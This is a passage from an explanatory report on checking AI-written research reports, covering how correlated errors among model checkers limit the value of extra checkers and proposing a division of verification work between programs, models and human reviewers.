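A second model that sees only the answer can detect contradictions and claims that conflict with its training data. A checker that can open the source can also find invented figures, such as Northtown's 18%. A person with a checklist can look for errors they would otherwise skip. The studies of these methods used different errors, so readers can't rank the methods by comparing their percentages.

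### Why two checkers can miss the same error

A second checker is most useful when it misses different errors from the first. Suppose a report contains 100 errors and each of two checkers misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker will also miss a fifth of the first one's 20, so 4 errors will get past both. If their misses are correlated, the earlier formula for recalling two facts applies, and the number that get past both is

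100 × (0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8)

where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, about 9 errors get past both checkers, and with 0.56, about 13 do. At a correlation of 1, all 20 do, and the second checker adds nothing.

Song's results imply a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the misses of Claude and GPT-5.4. In the first set of runs, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors when reviewing in a new session, and GPT-5.4 missed 86. Of these, 65 were missed by both, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

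The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing between responses is a different task from finding errors in a report, so 0.56 is only a rough guide.

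One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, using similar methods. A mistake repeated on many web pages can mislead all of these models, and so can two people sharing a name. Still, Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation on their main test.

Choosing a model from another developer may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, close to the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate, and a panel of both kinds did slightly worse than the three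 leading models alone.

Adding more checkers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, which is the third step in an automated checker. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes their votes worth about as much as

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these errors may have been defensible, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed.

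### Dividing the work

These results suggest using programs and models for checks that are easy to repeat, and having people review uncertain claims and the links between facts. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this division than for others.

| Task | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open links, compare references and quotations with the originals, redo calculations | A program | Tested for links, inference for the rest |
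| Check component claims against full documents | An automated checker that shows its evidence | Tested on research reports |
| Judge the component claims about which the checker is unsure | A person who sees the evidence but not the verdict | Tested on single sentences |
| Look for errors that reviewers tend to skip | A person with a short checklist | Partly tested, with ten scientists, a longer list and no comparison group |
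| Read the whole text for further errors | A different, capable model in a new session | Tested on planted errors, though the benefit of using a different model is uncertain |
| Check linking claims, omissions and the main conclusion | A person with the sources | Inference |

The third row comes from Jain and colleagues, who ran their checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They kept its most common verdict when more than 62% of the valid runs agreed on it, and had people judge the other 280 sentences. The checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and people alone 80.6%. Together they reached 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also saw the checker's evidence. The human verdicts were majority votes among several raters, so a single reviewer would probably do somewhat worse.

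A checker's confidence is a less reliable guide when an important decision depends on the claim, because all 50 runs can make the same mistake. A person should check those claims even when every run agrees.

The advice to give linking claims to people is an inference, because Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how well human readers detect the reordered stories. People may also find false links hard to spot. Specialists working alone missed more than a quarter of all the errors that Huang and colleagues planted, some of which were reversed causes and merged facts. The reviewer should therefore work from an evidence table and not rely on noticing a false link while reading.
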